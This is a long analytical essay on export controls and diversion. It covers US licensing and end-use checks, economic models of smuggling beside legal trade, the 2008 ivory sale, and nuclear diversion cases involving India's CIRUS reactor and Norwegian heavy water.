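# Licensed Sales and Illicit Diversion: Evidence from Nuclear, Arms and Dual-Use Export Controls, and Its Use for AI Chips

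## How legal sales of controlled goods work and how diversion is found

Export controls are government rules on which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country, who may receive them and what the recipient may do with them. Few of these rules ban a product outright. Governments allow sales to some buyers and refuse others, so legal trade in a product usually exists alongside attempts to get it to people who are barred from having it. Diversion is the transfer of a legally sold item to a user, place or use that the seller's government has not allowed.

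Lawful trade can make diversion easier to find or easier to hide, depending mostly on the paperwork. If the government has a record of the buyer, quantity and address for a sale, someone who later checks on the goods can tell whether any are missing. Without both the record and the check, lawful trade mainly makes it easier to pass off smuggled goods as legitimate.

Many controlled goods are dual-use. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a Commerce Department agency, licenses their export under the Export Administration Regulations. *Part 730* of those regulations defines a dual-use item as one with civil applications as well as applications related to the military, terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. For example, a machine tool that shapes parts for airliners can usually shape parts for missiles too.

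### One sale, from application to inspection

Suppose an American manufacturer wants to sell a factory in Shenyang a $400,000 machine tool that needs a license for export to China. The manufacturer applies for the license and attaches an end-user certificate, a signed statement of who will use the machine and for what. China's Ministry of Commerce issues the certificate. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 748.10 People's Republic of China (PRC) End-User Statement* requires one, under the ministry's seal, for any computer that needs a license and for most other licensed goods worth more than $50,000 in total. The certificate must state the end user, the end use, the quantity and the dollar value. Goods bound for Hong Kong do not need one.

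Certificates normally include a promise not to pass the item on. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's wording, acceptance of the standard form that buyers sign themselves does not permit re-export, even if the buyer wrote on the form that it intended to re-export.

The license review is the first chance to test the promises in a certificate. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Part 750* sets the timetable. BIS looks at the item, the stated use, the reliability of each party and any intelligence about them. Within nine days it must approve the application, announce its intent to deny it, return it or refer it to other departments, chiefly Defense, Energy and State. Those departments have 30 days to make a recommendation, and BIS treats silence as no objection. Disputes go up through a series of interagency committees and can reach the president. The whole process must finish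 within 90 days, not counting certain steps such as a pre-license check, in which officials establish that the buyer exists and is reliable.

Such checks are rare. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 counts 54 of them, compared with roughly 30,500 applications processed in calendar 2025, which took an average of 62 days each. So BIS decides nearly every application from documents. It approved 85% of almost 38,000 applications in fiscal 2023, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026).

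If BIS approves the export of the machine tool, the license covers that item, that use and those parties, normally for four years. The exporter may exceed the approved value by up to 10% but may not exceed the approved number of machines. The license often has conditions, such as a duty to report, which the exporter must pass on to the buyer in writing.

Reviewing departments put much of their effort into license conditions, but these can later be dropped or lapse. Defense Department officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, of seven licenses from which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had dropped conditions after an interagency committee had agreed to them. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) reports that BIS acknowledged five of the seven and called the dropped conditions repetitive or irrelevant to the sale. Under BIS rules, when a product stops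 requiring a license, buyers are no longer bound by the conditions they accepted on earlier shipments, though past violations remain punishable.

The exporter files an electronic declaration with the government at shipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 758* requires the declaration to include the license number, an item description identical to the one on the license, the parties' names and addresses, the quantity and the value. Officials can therefore compare shipments with the amount they approved.

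BIS may later carry out a post-shipment check. A BIS specialist selects the transaction from shipping records, license files and intelligence reports, and an export control officer, usually posted at an embassy, visits the factory to see whether the machine is there and being used as the license allows. The visit ends in one of three ratings. "Favorable" means full compliance. "Unfavorable" means signs of misuse or diversion. "Unverified" means the officer could not complete the check, for example because the buyer refused or there was no company at the address. An unfavorable or unverified rating should put the buyer on a watch list, and an unfavorable one should also open an investigative lead.

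Practice falls well short of this. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) found 642 post-shipment checks on record for China and Hong Kong over fiscal years 2020 to 2024, or about one for every 14,600 of the 9.35 million exports. Those exports include harmless goods, so the ratio is a poor guide to how well BIS covers sensitive ones. Better evidence is that 23 of the 642 checks never took place, which BIS managers learned only from the auditors, and that in 13 other cases the check went badly but nobody put the Chinese parties on the watch list.

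This lapse dates back to at least the early 2000s. The Arms Control Association's *Dual-Use Exports Largely Go Unchecked* reported 428 checks and more than 26,000 approvals over fiscal years 2000 to 2002. GAO's *Export Controls* (2004) concluded that the checks gave only limited assurance about how buyers used the goods. According to FreightWaves's summary of GAO's reasons, inspectors often did not look at the license conditions and lacked the training to judge them, China restricted access to sites, and the results had little influence on later licenses.

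### Banned, licensed and license-free

The Shenyang sale is a licensed one. The same machine could instead fall under a ban, or need no license at all.

Most bans are license requirements under which officials almost never grant a license. Exporters can apply to ship sensitive dual-use goods to Russia, for example, but since February 2022 BIS's policy has been to deny these applications. Under a presumption of denial, which is slightly less strict, officials refuse unless there is a special reason to approve. Moving a product from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review can allow licensed sales without changing the list of controlled goods. BIS did this for some advanced chips in January 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026).

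An exporter can sell a product without a license if the product doesn't need one for that destination, often because its performance falls below a threshold, or if the sale fits an exemption. American regulations call these exemptions license exceptions. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 740*, the exporter judges its own eligibility, and using an exception counts as certifying that the sale meets the terms. The exporter must keep records.

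A license-free sale can still leave a record. The exporter must generally file a customs declaration when goods under a single tariff heading are worth more than $2,500, and for China, Russia and Venezuela it must file for everything on the control list, whatever the value. The Federal Register's *Foreign Trade Regulations* (2008) confirm that officials use these filings to spot unauthorized buyers and destinations as well as to compile statistics. But without a license process, the government has no application, stated end use, end-user certificate, review by other departments or conditions for an inspector to check. It also lacks serial numbers, which the declaration must include only for certain firearms or when a license adds the requirement. Because the filing covers only departure from the United States, there may be no American filing when the first buyer resells the goods abroad or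 when the product ships from a factory in another country.

Officials have long known about this gap. GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2004), a report on cruise missile and drone technology, warned that authorities found it increasingly hard to limit or track dual-use items that were not on the control lists. Companies could partly fill the gap by collecting the missing statements themselves. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) cites a trade press report that a BIS official recommended this in March 2025 for all exports under the regulations, even low-technology goods that rarely need a license. Exporters would keep the statements in their files, where investigators who already suspect diversion could request them, but the statements would not help much in raising that suspicion.

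### Two kinds of leak and four effects

An expert paper on ammunition for the United Nations (2020) notes that diversion has no agreed definition, and defines it as movement from the legal to the illicit realm. Marsh (2019), in *Preventing Diversion*, defines it as movement from authorized to unauthorized possession or use, and argues that the Arms Trade Treaty covers diversion both during and after a transfer. Both definitions cover only goods that were once legal, so they leave out much of what enforcement agencies pursue.

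Suppose the factory in Shenyang has licenses for ten machines. If it sends one of them to a missile plant, that is diversion through the channel, because the government approved the item and the buyer broke the terms. If a trader brings an eleventh machine into China via a third country, with no approval for China, that is smuggling beside the channel. Anyone who sees the eleventh machine on a factory floor may well assume it was licensed for China.

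The two leaks call for different remedies. Inspecting the factory and counting its machines can expose the first, but may miss the second if the eleventh machine is in a building that no license mentions. Closing the channel ends new diversion through it but does not directly stop the trader.

A legal channel can affect these leaks in four ways. One is the camouflage effect, in which illicit goods are less likely to be detected when they mix with legal ones. Economists have built this idea into formal models of smuggling. When no machine of this type is allowed in China, a single photograph of one there is evidence of a crime, but when hundreds are there lawfully, the photograph proves nothing until someone establishes which machine it shows.

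The record effect works in the opposite direction, because legal trade leaves records of names, quantities, serial numbers and access rights that make diversion easier to detect. The investigator with the photograph can tell the eleventh machine from the ten licensed ones by checking its serial number against the list of licensed machines. Whether a channel is licensed or license-free therefore matters a great deal, since legal sales through either make diverted goods harder to spot, but only licensed sales reliably produce the records needed to identify them.

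Legal sales also meet some of the demand that smugglers would otherwise supply. A factory that can buy its machines openly has less reason to pay a smuggler's markup. The size of this effect depends on whether the legal buyers would otherwise have smuggled and whether the legal product is good enough for them. Licensing other buyers does not give a weapons laboratory that cannot get a license any less reason to smuggle.

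Finally, a legal sales channel changes how buyers and courts see the rule. Criminal export cases in the United States generally depend on whether the defendant knowingly broke the law, and a defendant can more easily claim an honest mistake when similar goods ship lawfully every week. Buyers who expect a product to become license-free next year may not take this year's conditions very seriously, since the conditions would then lapse. However, a government that sells to a buyer can threaten to stop, which it cannot do with a buyer it already refuses.

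### How diversion comes to light

Post-shipment checks are the most formal source of detection, and at their best they let an inspector reconcile what the exporter shipped with what can be found. Customs data are the widest source, and analysts search them for odd routes, new companies with large orders, and mismatches in mirror trade data, where the exporting and importing countries have recorded the same trade differently. If the maker kept a list of serial numbers, an investigator can trace a recovered item back to its first sale. Intelligence services and informants, who are often employees or competitors, can expose schemes even when the paperwork is perfect.

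Some of these sources depend on a license much more than others. Reconciliation is nearly impossible without a record of who should have what, but an informant can report diversion without such a record.

In practice, information from one source is used to guide the use of another, but the links between them are weak. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of … Enforcement of Russia and Belarus Export Controls* (2026) describes specialists searching millions of shipping records by hand and in spreadsheets to choose which buyers to visit. One specialist looked at transactions 12 months old, while another went back as far as five years. A senior BIS official likened the work to finding a needle in a haystack.

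### Why counts of caught cases mislead

Counts of caught cases cannot by themselves show whether licensed trade leaks more than license-free trade. The number of caught cases is the number of diversions multiplied by the chance of catching each one, and that chance differs between the two channels for the same reasons that make them worth comparing.

Suppose buyers divert 10 licensed machines and inspectors, using the license files, find half of them. Suppose buyers also divert 100 license-free machines and investigators find one in twenty. Each channel then shows five cases, even though buyers diverted ten times as many license-free machines. If inspectors found slightly more of the licensed machines, the license-free channel would appear to have less diversion. The counts are further distorted because they leave out the smuggling best hidden behind lawful trade.

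Reporting rules are likely to widen this gap, because a license-free sale has no application to report. The *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act*, which became law in 2025, requires an annual report to Congress on license applications and end-use checks for certain foreign buyers. It covers buyers in countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, and companies on two BIS lists. The law firm Thompson Hine, in *President Trump Signs Law Requiring Annual Report on Export Licenses Involving Certain Entities* (2025), lists the required contents, including the applicant, the item and its value, the end user, the decision and the result of any check.

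The checks do not establish how often exported goods are diverted. In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, officers made 676 checks related mainly to Russia or Belarus, covering both licensed and unlicensed exports. They rated 544 favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified. The share of bad results is about 6% if only the unfavorable checks are counted and about 20% if the unverified ones are included. Neither figure applies to exports in general, because specialists picked transactions that looked risky, and their methods for picking them varied.

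The count of completed cases also understates recent diversion. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that BIS generally needs four to five years to investigate and close a case, and that it had closed only seven of the 290 cases on Russia and Belarus it opened during the audit period. A sales channel that opened two years ago will therefore have few completed cases against it, even if many goods are diverted through it.

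Evidence that starts from the diverted goods is better. Inspectors who take a full inventory inside a weapons program, or investigators who trace the parts in a captured weapon, find items regardless of how they were sold and can then check which were licensed. Such inventories are rare, and they too are biased toward items with a legible serial number or maker's plate.

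## What economic theory says about smuggling beside legal trade, 1968 to 1991

The number of cases caught is a poor measure of how much diversion a legal channel hides, so the next best guide is the incentives of the people who divert goods. Economists have studied these incentives since the 1960s, mostly for taxed goods such as rubber and cigarettes. In their models, whether legal sales help smugglers depends on one assumption about how a smuggler's legal trade affects the chance of getting caught.

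### Deterrence, and legal trade as cover

The economics of deterrence starts with Becker's 1968 essay *Crime and Punishment* (reprinted 1974). Becker argued that people break the law when they expect to gain more from crime than from spending the same time and money on something else. If Y is the offender's income from the crime, f the punishment, p the chance of conviction and U the value the offender places on an outcome, the crime is worth pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y). The state can lower this value by raising p or f, and Becker treated p mainly as something the state raises by spending more on police and courts. Becker also remarked that criminals prefer cash to checks because cash leaves no record.

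Bhagwati and Hansen (1973), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Smuggling*, examined whether smuggling makes a country richer or poorer when a tariff already distorts its trade. Smugglers in their model avoid the tariff but bear some extra cost, such as a longer route. That cost does not depend on how much anyone trades legally, so legal trade gives smugglers no cover. If smuggled goods undercut the duty-paid price, smugglers take the whole market. If smuggled and legal goods both sell at the duty-paid price, the two can coexist, but then the country always loses, because it bears the extra cost and consumers pay no less.

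Indonesia in the 1950s and 1960s did not fit this account. *A Theory of Smuggling with Application to Indonesia* (Pitt, 1979), the working paper behind a 1981 article, found legal exports and smuggling at the same time as a gap between domestic prices and what legal exporters earned. From 1955 to 1964, rubber sold inside the country for almost 37% more than an exporter could earn by shipping it legally, and around the start of 1962 it sold for nearly twice as much. Yet firms kept exporting some rubber legally, apparently at a loss.

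Pitt argued that the legal shipments hid the illegal ones. Much of the smuggled rubber left openly through official ports, where firms understated the weight or grade of a cargo or left it off the invoice. A firm that bought a great deal of rubber and declared hardly any exports would attract attention, so it was worth declaring some even at a loss.

In Pitt's model, legal trade is an input into smuggling. If a firm doubles both its legal trade and its attempted smuggling, twice as much smuggling gets through, so the success rate depends on the ratio of legal trade to attempted smuggling. Bhagwati and Hansen's model is the special case in which extra legal trade adds no cover.

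The rubber prices are not conclusive, because smuggled rubber also earned foreign currency that was worth more on the black market, and this alone could have pushed up the domestic price. But it would not explain why firms kept exporting legally at a loss. Imports showed a similar gap. *Smuggling and Parallel Markets for Exports* (Fausti, 1991) cites a 1974 finding by the economist Richard Cooper that Indonesian goods with tariffs of up to 100% sold wholesale for an average of 82% of their full duty-paid price.

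Pitt took enforcement as given. Martin and Panagariya (1984), in *Smuggling, trade, and price disparity*, added Becker's uncertainty to the firm's decision, so that a firm weighs the tariff it would save against the chance of detection. Their model showed that the earlier models differ in what they assume determines that chance. If it depends on how much the firm trades legally, the result is Pitt's price gap. If it depends only on the total amount smuggled, legal and illegal trade coexist without a gap, as in Bhagwati and Hansen.

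### Does detection depend on the total or on the share?

Suppose a firm moves 100 illicit units alongside 900 legal ones, and customs seizes a fraction of the illicit units equal to the square of their share in the firm's trade. The share is 10%, so the firm loses 1% of its illicit units, or one unit. With only 100 legal units, the share is 50% and the firm loses 25 units. If the fraction seized depended only on the number of illicit units, the firm would lose the same number in both cases, and the additional 800 legal units would give it no protection.

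Which assumption fits a given good depends on how inspectors check it. If a customs officer opens a fixed number of crates, the chance of finding contraband rises with its share of the cargo. An inspector who knows how many units a firm received, and can count them all, will notice that 100 are missing whether the firm received 200 or 1,000. Good records and full counts therefore make the share matter less.

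*Smuggling, Camouflaging, and Market Structure* (Jensen, Thursby and Thursby, 1988), a working paper that the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published in 1991, develops the share version most fully. It aims to explain why some firms in real markets smuggle while others stay honest. Pitt's model and Martin and Panagariya's could not explain this, because in both of them every surviving firm smuggles once smuggling is profitable.

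Their firms import an identical good at a world price w, owe a tariff at rate t and sell at a market price P, which falls as total imports rise. A firm that imports q units chooses the share x that it will try to smuggle. Each smuggled unit gets through with probability s(x, e), where e is the level of enforcement. This probability falls, at an increasing rate, as either the share or enforcement rises, and it is 1 when the share is zero. Smuggling also costs the firm c × e per unit, for instance in special packaging or bribes, and c is lower for firms with experience or family ties to officials. Expected profit is

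[s(x, e)P − w − ce]xq + [P − w(1 + t)](1 − x)q.

The first part is the profit on the smuggled units, some of which the firm loses, and the second is the profit on the legal ones. The first few smuggled units run almost no risk, so a firm will smuggle at least a little whenever the tariff saved on a unit is greater than the cost of smuggling it:

wt > ce.

Well-connected firms may pass this test while others fail it. If these firms are few enough that the market price stays above the duty-paid cost, honest traders survive beside them. If well-connected firms can enter freely, they compete the price down until honest traders have to leave.

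How much a firm smuggles depends on how fast the risk rises. With the squared loss rate from the example above, the firm does best by smuggling the share x at which the net saving on a unit, wt − ce, equals 3Px². If the product sells for $1,000 and smuggling a unit saves $30 after costs, that share is 10%. The firm then loses only 1% of its contraband, an average of $10 per smuggled unit. But each added unit also makes the rest more conspicuous, so smuggling one more costs the firm $30 in expected losses. If the net saving rises to $120, the best share is 20%.

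This condition does not depend on the firm's size, so at a given market price, a firm that trades twice as much will smuggle twice as much and lose the same small fraction. If detection works this way, a government that doubles legal sales without improving its checks also doubles the amount of smuggling that can stay hidden.

Jensen and colleagues tested the model on American cigarettes. State taxes differed widely, and distributors in high-tax states bought from wholesalers in low-tax North Carolina and, less often, Kentucky. They paid the wholesalers extra to leave off the tax stamp, then applied a counterfeit stamp for their own state. Most smokers did not know the cigarettes were contraband.

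The test used 232 observations from 29 states for 1975 to 1982. It modeled tax-paid sales per person as a function of price, income, prices in neighboring states, past sales and a time trend, and then added the difference between the state's tax and North Carolina's. Without large-scale smuggling, this difference should have had no further effect. It had a statistically significant effect, but only at the 10% level in one version and the 5% level in the other.

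The second part of the test used retail prices, which in the model fall below the full tax-paid cost only if every firm smuggles. In six states that had called counterfeit stamps a serious problem, Jensen and colleagues found prices that low in only 7 of 48 state-years by one measure of normal markups and 16 by another. They took this as a sign that some firms smuggled and others did not.

This is weak evidence for the camouflage effect. The prices would look the same without smuggling, so the inference depends on the sales figures and on what enforcement agencies already knew. Neither part of the test measured the chance of detection, so the idea that legal sales lower it remained an assumption.

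### What a sighting proves

When a controlled product can be traded legally, seeing one is weaker evidence of smuggling. Suppose a country holds 80,000 licensed units and 20,000 smuggled ones. If an investigator finds a unit and knows nothing else about it, the chance that it was smuggled is 20%, compared with 100% under a ban.

Serial numbers on file can remove this ambiguity, and a smuggler who copies a licensed number risks having it turn up in two places. Even a list of addresses helps a great deal. Suppose 95% of the licensed units are at their licensed addresses and none of the smuggled units are at those addresses. That leaves 20,000 smuggled and 4,000 licensed units elsewhere, so a unit found elsewhere has an 83% chance of being illicit.

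The percentage measures how strongly a sighting indicates smuggling, not how much smuggling there is. If 50,000 units are smuggled despite a ban, every sighting is conclusive evidence of smuggling, but those units are still in the wrong hands. If legal sales cut smuggling from 20,000 units to 5,000, the percentage would be about 6%, so a sighting would be weaker evidence than before even though there was less smuggling.

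### What a buyer stands to lose

The smugglers in Jensen and colleagues' model pay no fines. The model also covers only a single period, so it leaves out the future trade that licensed buyers often stand to lose.

Say that a buyer gains G from diverting goods if nobody notices. If the government catches the buyer, that gain is lost, and the buyer also pays a penalty F and forfeits future legal business worth V. With a detection probability of p, the buyer can expect (1 − p)G − p(F + V). Diversion stops paying when

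p > G / (G + F + V).

With G and F both at $10 million and no future business at stake, the government must catch more than 50% of diversions to deter them. If the buyer also has $80 million of legal business to lose, the threshold falls to 10%.

The formula assumes that the government takes back the gain. If the buyer keeps it, which is plausible when cases take years to close, the threshold becomes G / (F + V). That is 11% for the buyer with $80 million at stake and 100% for the buyer with nothing at stake, so no realistic level of detection would deter the second buyer.

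A shell company set up to place a few orders and then disappear has very little V, as does an employee who diverts goods for private gain and will have left by the time the company loses its license. Attitudes to risk also affect who smuggles. In Fausti's model, all firms have the same costs and differ only in caution, and the less cautious ones smuggle while the others trade legally.

Opening a legal channel can therefore deter some buyers from diverting goods while making diversion safer for others. Suppose the chance of detection is 40% under a ban and 15% under licensing, because legal trade camouflages diversion. An established company would divert under the ban, since 40% is below its threshold of 50%. Under licensing, having $80 million of legal business to protect lowers its threshold to 10%, so a 15% chance of detection is enough to deter it. A shell company would divert in both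 cases, and is less likely to be caught under licensing.

All this depends on V being large. V is small if the buyer believes the seller's government needs the sales too much to cut anyone off, or expects the channel to close next year whatever the buyer does.

### The ivory sale of 2008

Researchers have rarely tested statistically how legal sales affect smuggling, because smugglers hide the quantities they trade. Elephant poaching is an exception because poachers leave carcasses that researchers can count.

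The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) banned international trade in ivory in 1989. In July 2008 it approved China as a buyer, along with Japan, in a one-time sale of government stockpiles from four southern African countries. China bought 62 tons that autumn, and Japan bought 45. Supporters hoped that legal ivory would undercut poachers.

Hsiang and Sekar (2016), in *Does Legalization Reduce Black Market Activity*, argued that the sale had the opposite effect. In their theory, buyers do not treat legal and illegal ivory as the same product, so 100 kilograms of legal ivory should displace less than 100 kilograms of illegal ivory. If illegal supply and demand respond equally strongly to price, it displaces 50 kilograms. But a legal sale may also make ivory respectable and create new customers, and it may allow smuggled ivory to pass as legal. Hsiang and Sekar call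 this last effect masking, and it closely resembles the camouflage effect. Theory alone cannot determine which of these effects is larger.

Hsiang and Sekar used a monitoring program that CITES had set up after a 1999 sale, for which nobody had collected the data needed to judge the result. Rangers and researchers at each site record the share of dead elephants that poachers killed. Across 77 sites in 38 countries from 2003 to 2013, this share averaged 0.34 before the 2008 sale and 0.50 afterward. It jumped abruptly by 0.13 in 2008, which they calculated corresponds to about 66% more poaching. Seizure records suggested that smuggling out of Africa rose by about 71%, though seizures also depend on how thoroughly customs officers search.

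CITES's *A Statement from the MIKE and ETIS Technical Advisory Group* (2016), written by the experts who advise on the monitoring data, called Hsiang and Sekar's study fundamentally flawed. The group said that poaching had been rising steadily since 2006, and that the jump appeared only because the study gave a site with a few carcasses as much weight as one with hundreds. It added that the financial crisis, cheaper shipping and growing Chinese demand for luxuries could also have encouraged poaching around 2008.

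Do, Levchenko and Ma, in *To trade or not to trade elephant ivory*, made the statistical objection more precise. They found the jump only at smaller sites, while seven large sites accounted for just over half of all poached carcasses. Of the nearly 1,000 carcasses recorded in 2008, reclassifying seven at the very smallest sites from poached to natural deaths was enough to make that year's jump statistically insignificant. Ivory prices in Africa and China also did not change noticeably in 2008.

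Hsiang and Sekar answered most of these points. Their reply, *Evidence Should Be Used in Global Management of Endangered Species* (2016), showed that Chinese sales of gold, jewelry and diamonds did not jump in 2008, and neither did poaching of other species in the data they could find. Shipping was unusually expensive for much of 2008 and became cheap too late to explain the jump in elephant poaching. In the 2019 revision of their paper, they weighted each site by its average number of carcasses and still found a jump of 0.128, although the weighting substantially changed the trend before the sale. They also argued that steady prices prove little, because masking lowers the price of illegal ivory while new demand raises it.

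*A statistically robust method for analyzing illegal elephant poaching* (2016), one of the analyses that the CITES group cited against Hsiang and Sekar, also found that the poached share rose after the sale, by 25%. So the disagreement is partly over how large and sudden the increase was. Monthly data might settle the timing, but CITES's agreements with the countries that collect the data kept Hsiang and Sekar from seeing them.

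Even if the jump was real, it could have come from new demand rather than masking. Evidence on Chinese attitudes counts somewhat against the demand explanation. *Study finds public opinion on ivory in China shifts over two decades* (McAlpine, 2023) describes Yale-led research which found that opinion became less favorable to ivory after the sale, although many conservationists had expected the opposite. However, the views of the general public may differ from those of people who buy ivory.

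There is also direct but anecdotal evidence of masking. China required a photo identity card for every legal ivory carving larger than a trinket. The journalist Bryan Christy, quoted by Hsiang and Sekar, reported that dealers sold carvings without their cards and then used the cards for similar-looking carvings made from smuggled ivory. The photographs were too small to tell the pieces apart, and the cards acquired a market value. Smugglers can therefore exploit a record that does not identify one particular object.

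Later events loosely fit the same explanation. Shi, Xu and Zhou (2024), in *No Trade, No Killing*, found that poaching fell by 50% when China closed its legal ivory market. But poaching has other causes. *African elephant poaching rates correlate with local poverty* links it to poverty, national corruption and the price of ivory. The 2008 sale probably did not reduce poaching and may well have increased it. How much of any increase came from camouflage is unknown.

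### Where these models fit strategic goods badly

The tariff models define harm in a way that does not fit strategic goods. A smuggled cigarette costs the state some tax and saves the smoker some money, which is why Jensen and colleagues could show that stricter enforcement may leave a country worse off. When a missile component is smuggled, a lower price for the forbidden buyer is part of the damage. Jensen and colleagues also assume that the government can resell confiscated goods on the same market, and they concede in a footnote that this would be a poor assumption if the aim were to restrict consumption.

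The models also use expected quantities. A bootlegger who loses 1% of a cargo does only slightly worse than one who loses nothing. But a weapons program may need only ten machines, and it could get all of them despite a seizure rate that would ruin a cigarette smuggler. If the program needs 1,000 machines to be useful, however, even modest losses could delay it by years.

The gain from smuggling also differs. A cigarette distributor can always buy legally by paying the tax, so the most it can gain by smuggling is the tax it avoids. A weapons laboratory barred from buying has no legal option at any price, and it may be funded by a state with a large budget. Enforcement differs too. In the tariff models, customs officers at the smuggler's own ports enforce the law. Under export controls, the seller's government wants to stop the trade, but the government at the destination may be indifferent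 or may be the customer.

Other differences make strategic goods easier to control. One batch of rubber or cigarettes is interchangeable with another, and Jensen and colleagues assume an identical product. Machine tools usually carry serial numbers, so a firm's chance of escaping detection may not depend on its legal volume. Ivory comes from poachers who keep no records, whereas a few known manufacturers make most advanced equipment and can record the first buyer of every unit before any smuggler handles it.

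## Civil nuclear exports and the rise of inspection, 1956 to 1997

The first exporters of nuclear reactors knew who had bought each one and where it was, but they could do little to check how the buyer used it and relied on a promise of peaceful use. Between the 1950s and the 1990s, supplier governments and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which was founded in 1957, gradually replaced that promise with measurements of the nuclear material.

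### Canada's reactor and India's promise

A reactor turns some of its uranium fuel into plutonium. Once a chemical plant has separated it from the spent fuel, the plutonium can go into new fuel or into a bomb.

In April 1956 Canada agreed to give India a research reactor, later known as CIRUS, as foreign aid. According to the archive summary *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), Canada covered the external costs of designing, building and installing it, and India promised to use it only for peaceful purposes. The two governments postponed agreeing on the terms for supplying fuel.

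Canada and India settled those terms in 1960. A Canadian diplomat showed them to an American official, whose notes are the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1960). Canada would supply up to 100 fuel elements. India's Atomic Energy Commission would keep the records, inspect itself and count the fuel once a year. Canada could ask for a joint audit, but the two countries would have to write the report together. The audit would cover only plutonium from Canadian fuel, although both sides accepted that nobody could tell it apart from plutonium made in Indian fuel in the same reactor.

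The American official replied that Canada had no safeguards. Speaking off the record, the diplomat also disagreed with the terms and explained that Canada had been in no position to insist. Canada feared that if it did, India would start the reactor with Indian fuel and no Canadian advisers, and that a failure would damage Canada's prestige. Canada could hardly threaten to end a project it was so worried about losing.

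The United States sold India heavy water, which slows neutrons enough for a reactor to run on natural uranium. The US Atomic Energy Commission approved 21 short tons at $28 a pound, or almost $1.2 million. The contract, quoted in a State Department telegram (1970), limited the water to "research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes" and barred resale.

Signs of another purpose appeared early. According to the International Business Times, a declassified American report from the 1960s noted that India was changing the reactor's fuel as often as every six months. Fuel removed early yields plutonium better suited to weapons. Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s* reports that Canadian experts later concluded that some fuel had received a low enough dose to produce weapons-grade plutonium, and that India could make up to 12 kilograms of plutonium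 a year.

In November 1970 the United States warned India that it would not regard any nuclear explosive as peaceful, because the technology is the same as for a weapon. India did not accept this reading of the contract. *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (Schneider, 1974), a diplomatic cable, cites a 1972 opinion from Canada's nuclear regulator that India could easily divert enough material for a first device and pass it off as scrap or processing losses. Yet *India's Nuclear Intentions* (US Embassy Canada, 1972) reports that the regulator's chairman, just back from India, saw "no chance" of a test under India's leaders at the time.

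India exploded a device on May 18, 1974, using plutonium from the CIRUS reactor, and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. Canada then ended all nuclear cooperation with India, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2006). Three months later, the Atomic Energy Commission's *Staff Paper on NSSM 156* (1974) was still urging the U.S. government to find out whether India had used American heavy water to make the plutonium.

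This was diversion through the channel, although the reactor never moved. Canadian and American officials knew where it was, how India ran it and roughly how much plutonium it could make, but they had no independent count of the plutonium and no agreed definition of "peaceful".

### What the suppliers changed

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, already obliged its members to require IAEA inspection of the nuclear material and specialized equipment they exported to countries without nuclear weapons. A committee of suppliers drew up a "trigger list" of the goods that required inspection. But India and France had not joined the treaty, and the list did not cover technology such as designs.

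After the Indian test, Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, told Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had also been "lousy". The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) describes the secret talks that followed, in which Canada, France, Japan, West Germany, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group's history, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Netherlands* (2000), lists the conditions it published in 1978. Buyers' governments had to give formal assurances against any explosive use, which dealt with India's argument about peaceful explosions. They also had to protect the material from theft. Suppliers were to be especially cautious about selling enrichment and reprocessing plants,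 which can produce bomb material directly.

The conditions applied only to what a supplier exported, so a buyer could still run other reactors without inspection. Washington wanted "full-scope" safeguards on everything nuclear in the buyer's country, but France objected, and the group stopped meeting in 1978 after its members could not agree on next steps. Under the narrower rule, India could have both inspected and uninspected reactors. In 1971 the IAEA had agreed to take over inspections of a later Canadian-supplied power station, in Rajasthan. India built its next reactors itself, and these were free of inspection as long as nothing that went into them carried an inspection requirement.

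### Heavy water licensed for Frankfurt

*Germany's Heavy Water Laundry* (Milhollin, 1988) reports that a new reactor at Madras sat idle for almost two years because India could not make enough heavy water. India could have started the reactor at any time with heavy water the Soviet Union had already supplied, but the terms of that supply required inspection of any plutonium made with it.

A West German company owned by the broker Alfred Hempel had been buying Norwegian heavy water since 1976, usually one or two tons a year. In 1983 it ordered 15 tons. It gave the manufacturer, Norsk Hydro, an end-user statement that the water was for peaceful research, and an import certificate from the German economics ministry under which the water could not be sent elsewhere without German consent. Norway licensed the export to Frankfurt based on these documents.

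Hempel's company insisted on choosing the airline. That December, while the loaded plane was on the tarmac in Oslo, the pilot filed a new flight plan for Basel, and the control tower approved it. In Basel the plane picked up a second load of heavy water, from the Soviet Union, and flew on to Bombay via Dubai.

Norway learned of the diversion from the press in the spring of 1988, although the evidence had existed all along. The contract, the license and the shipping papers all named Frankfurt as the destination, but Swiss aviation records showed that the flight ended in Bombay. Hempel's company was also required to tell the German authorities when the heavy water arrived. It never did, and apparently nobody in Bonn or Oslo followed up. The order itself should have raised questions. One of Hempel's managers later told a German parliamentary committee that the company had given the address of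 a government research institute at Jülich, which had no need for 15 tons.

Norway asked Germany for a criminal investigation, but Germany closed the case at once on the grounds that its law applied only if the heavy water had entered the country. Even if Germany had won a conviction, the fine attached to the certificate was only 50,000 marks, which Milhollin compares with a profit of a million. That fine could not have deterred Hempel's company by itself. The company went on buying Norwegian heavy water until 1986.

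In 1985, several companies placed orders for 700, 900 and 950 kilograms of Soviet heavy water, staying below the one-ton threshold for international controls, then passed the water to a single buyer. A Soviet official later said that all of it had gone to one country that needed heavy water. Milhollin traces the shipment toward Bombay. The split orders avoided the controls altogether, whereas Norway's 1983 sale left a license and a certificate that investigators could use to confront the company five years later.

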